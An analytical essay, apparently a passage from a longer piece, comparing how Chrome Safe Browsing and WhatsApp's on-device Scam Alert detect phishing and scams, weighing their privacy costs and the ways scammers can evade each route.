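A phisher can't stop the lookup by changing his page, but he can prevent it by breaking into a site on the safe list. He can also get past the default check by using a new address that Google hasn't yet confirmed as unsafe. The device's owner can switch Safe Browsing off. In an Incognito window, or when the request fails, Chrome may fall back to the stored list of unsafe sites, which lets unknown addresses through. Someone who controls the network could cause this fallback by blocking the connection.

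The default check reveals little about the user. Chrome encrypts the first part of a hash of the web address and sends it through a relay that Fastly runs. Fastly receives the user's IP address but can't read the partial hash, and Google receives the partial hash without the IP address. Users who turn on Enhanced protection lose much of this privacy.

Known-safe lists work for the web because millions of people visit the same sites. Nearly every private photo or message is new, so a device that sent the server everything not on a known-safe list would upload almost all of them.

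### Scans that the server orders

Under enhanced protection, Google can order the browser to scan a page when it replies to an address lookup. In Chromium's June 2026 code, Chrome then sends a report even if the local models clear the page. When the order itself starts the scan, Chrome also skips the allowlist for phishing detection, because the developers wanted a "second opinion" on a suspicious address.

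The order also carries over through redirects. Chrome checks whether any address in the redirect chain came with an order, so a phisher can't escape the scan just by putting a fresh address at the end.

The rule for choosing which pages to scan is on Google's server, so a phisher can't extract it and test pages against it in private. He could install Chrome, turn on enhanced protection and see whether the server orders a scan, but each test would send Google the address he is trying to hide. His best option is probably to use an address with a good reputation, such as a hijacked site, because the server can only order a scan of a page if there is some reason to suspect it.

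The user can block this route, usually without meaning to, by using standard protection, browsing in an Incognito window, or reaching the daily limit on reports.

Enhanced protection already sends Google the addresses people visit, and a scan ordered by Google adds details of the pages the company suspects. Users also have to trust Google's choice of pages, since it could use the same mechanism to examine pages for reasons unrelated to fraud.

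### Reports from users

A person who recognises a scam can report it whether or not the local model flagged it. These reports bypass Chromium's allowlist and daily limit, take priority over automatic reports, and can include a screenshot. Google blocklisted 310 of the 315 test sites that Pourmohamad and colleagues reported directly.

User reports are hard to get. A phisher can't block a report, but he designs his page so that visitors notice nothing wrong, and many victims find out only after they have lost money. Two people who exchange illegal images have no reason to report each other.

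If one recipient in a hundred reports a scam, a scam sent to 300 people has a 95% chance of producing at least one report. Random sampling would have to upload 1% of everyone's items, including harmless ones, to do as well. But reports do little against a scam written for one person, and they don't protect people who receive a mass scam before the first report.

Reports can also be false. A shop might report a competitor's website as a scam, so the provider still has to check what it receives. People who report a chat choose what to disclose about themselves, but they also disclose messages that someone else wrote in private.

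### The provider's own crawlers

A crawler can find a phishing page before any user opens it. It needs nothing from users' devices, so users can't block it, and it reveals nothing about their browsing. But it can't open private chats or photo libraries, so it is useful mainly for public web pages.

The page's maker has the most control over this route because they can cloak the page or take it down before the crawler arrives. Google says enhanced protection can catch unsafe sites, such as very new or cloaked ones, before Safe Browsing has confirmed them as unsafe.

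Cloaking doesn't help a page evade the local model, and small changes that fool the local model don't hide the page from a crawler. The two checks are therefore useful together, although a determined phisher can use both techniques.

Chrome's default address check adds less independent protection. It depends on a blocklist that Google builds from crawling, reports and confirmed flags, so if all three miss a site, the check misses it too. Its main benefit is getting the results to users sooner.

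### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

With WhatsApp's Scam Alert, a user's report is the only one of these routes. When limited testing began in August 2026, the feature was off by default and available to some Android beta testers, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026). The phone checks messages from non-contacts and shows any warning itself, and the server can identify the message that caused the warning only if the user reports it.

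Meta said it chose this design because the model is small enough to run on a phone and effective without help from a server. Keeping the check on the phone also preserves end-to-end encryption, which sending messages to a server for confirmation would undermine.

Meta calls its detection model "simple enough to publish for independent review", and publishes the weights so researchers can verify that it looks only for scams. A public log that nobody can edit records every version, including experimental ones, before any phone receives it. Each phone also selects its own experimental group at random, so Meta can't quietly send one person a model that searches for something else. These safeguards address a serious objection to scanning private messages. A secret model on a server would be much harder for outsiders to inspect.

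One drawback is that the user, instead of the server, has to reject wrong flags. Without server confirmation, the hypothetical service would have about a hundred times as many false positives. People will keep taking the warnings seriously only if the model's real false positive rate is low.

Meta also learns less about what the model misses. When a user marks a suspicious chat as trusted, WhatsApp offers to send Meta the last five messages, which can show why the model was wrong. A missed scam triggers no warning and no such offer, so the user has to recognise and report it unprompted. Meta trained the model on patterns from reported conversations, so scams that people rarely recognise are likely to be rare in its training data.

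The design also makes it very easy for a scammer to test messages privately. He can run the published model on a computer, or send drafts to a second phone and see whether a warning appears. Even testing in an ordinary copy of the app doesn't expose his failed drafts, because Meta can't recover messages from the anonymous totals it collects. The public log also prevents Meta from using a secret version of the model that he couldn't test against.

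Publishing the weights probably adds little to this risk, because every phone that uses the feature already has a copy. It may also help Meta find weaknesses. Meta said it would extend its bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for finding flaws, to cover ways of systematically evading the model. The researchers' findings could provide some of the examples that the server doesn't receive, without exposing anyone's private messages. Meta can also send phones a new model without updating the app.

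This trade-off seems sensible for an encrypted messaging service. Known-safe lists and crawlers don't work for private conversations, and server-ordered scans would require grounds for suspecting a message the server can't read. Meta can't reliably measure missed scams without examining messages that neither the model nor the user had flagged.

ConsumerAffairs' *WhatsApp tests on-device warnings for suspected scam messages* pointed out that the restriction to unknown senders may also let through a scam from a friend's hijacked account, because the friend is already a contact. The scammer then doesn't have to evade the model, and Meta will learn of the message only if a recipient becomes suspicious and reports it.
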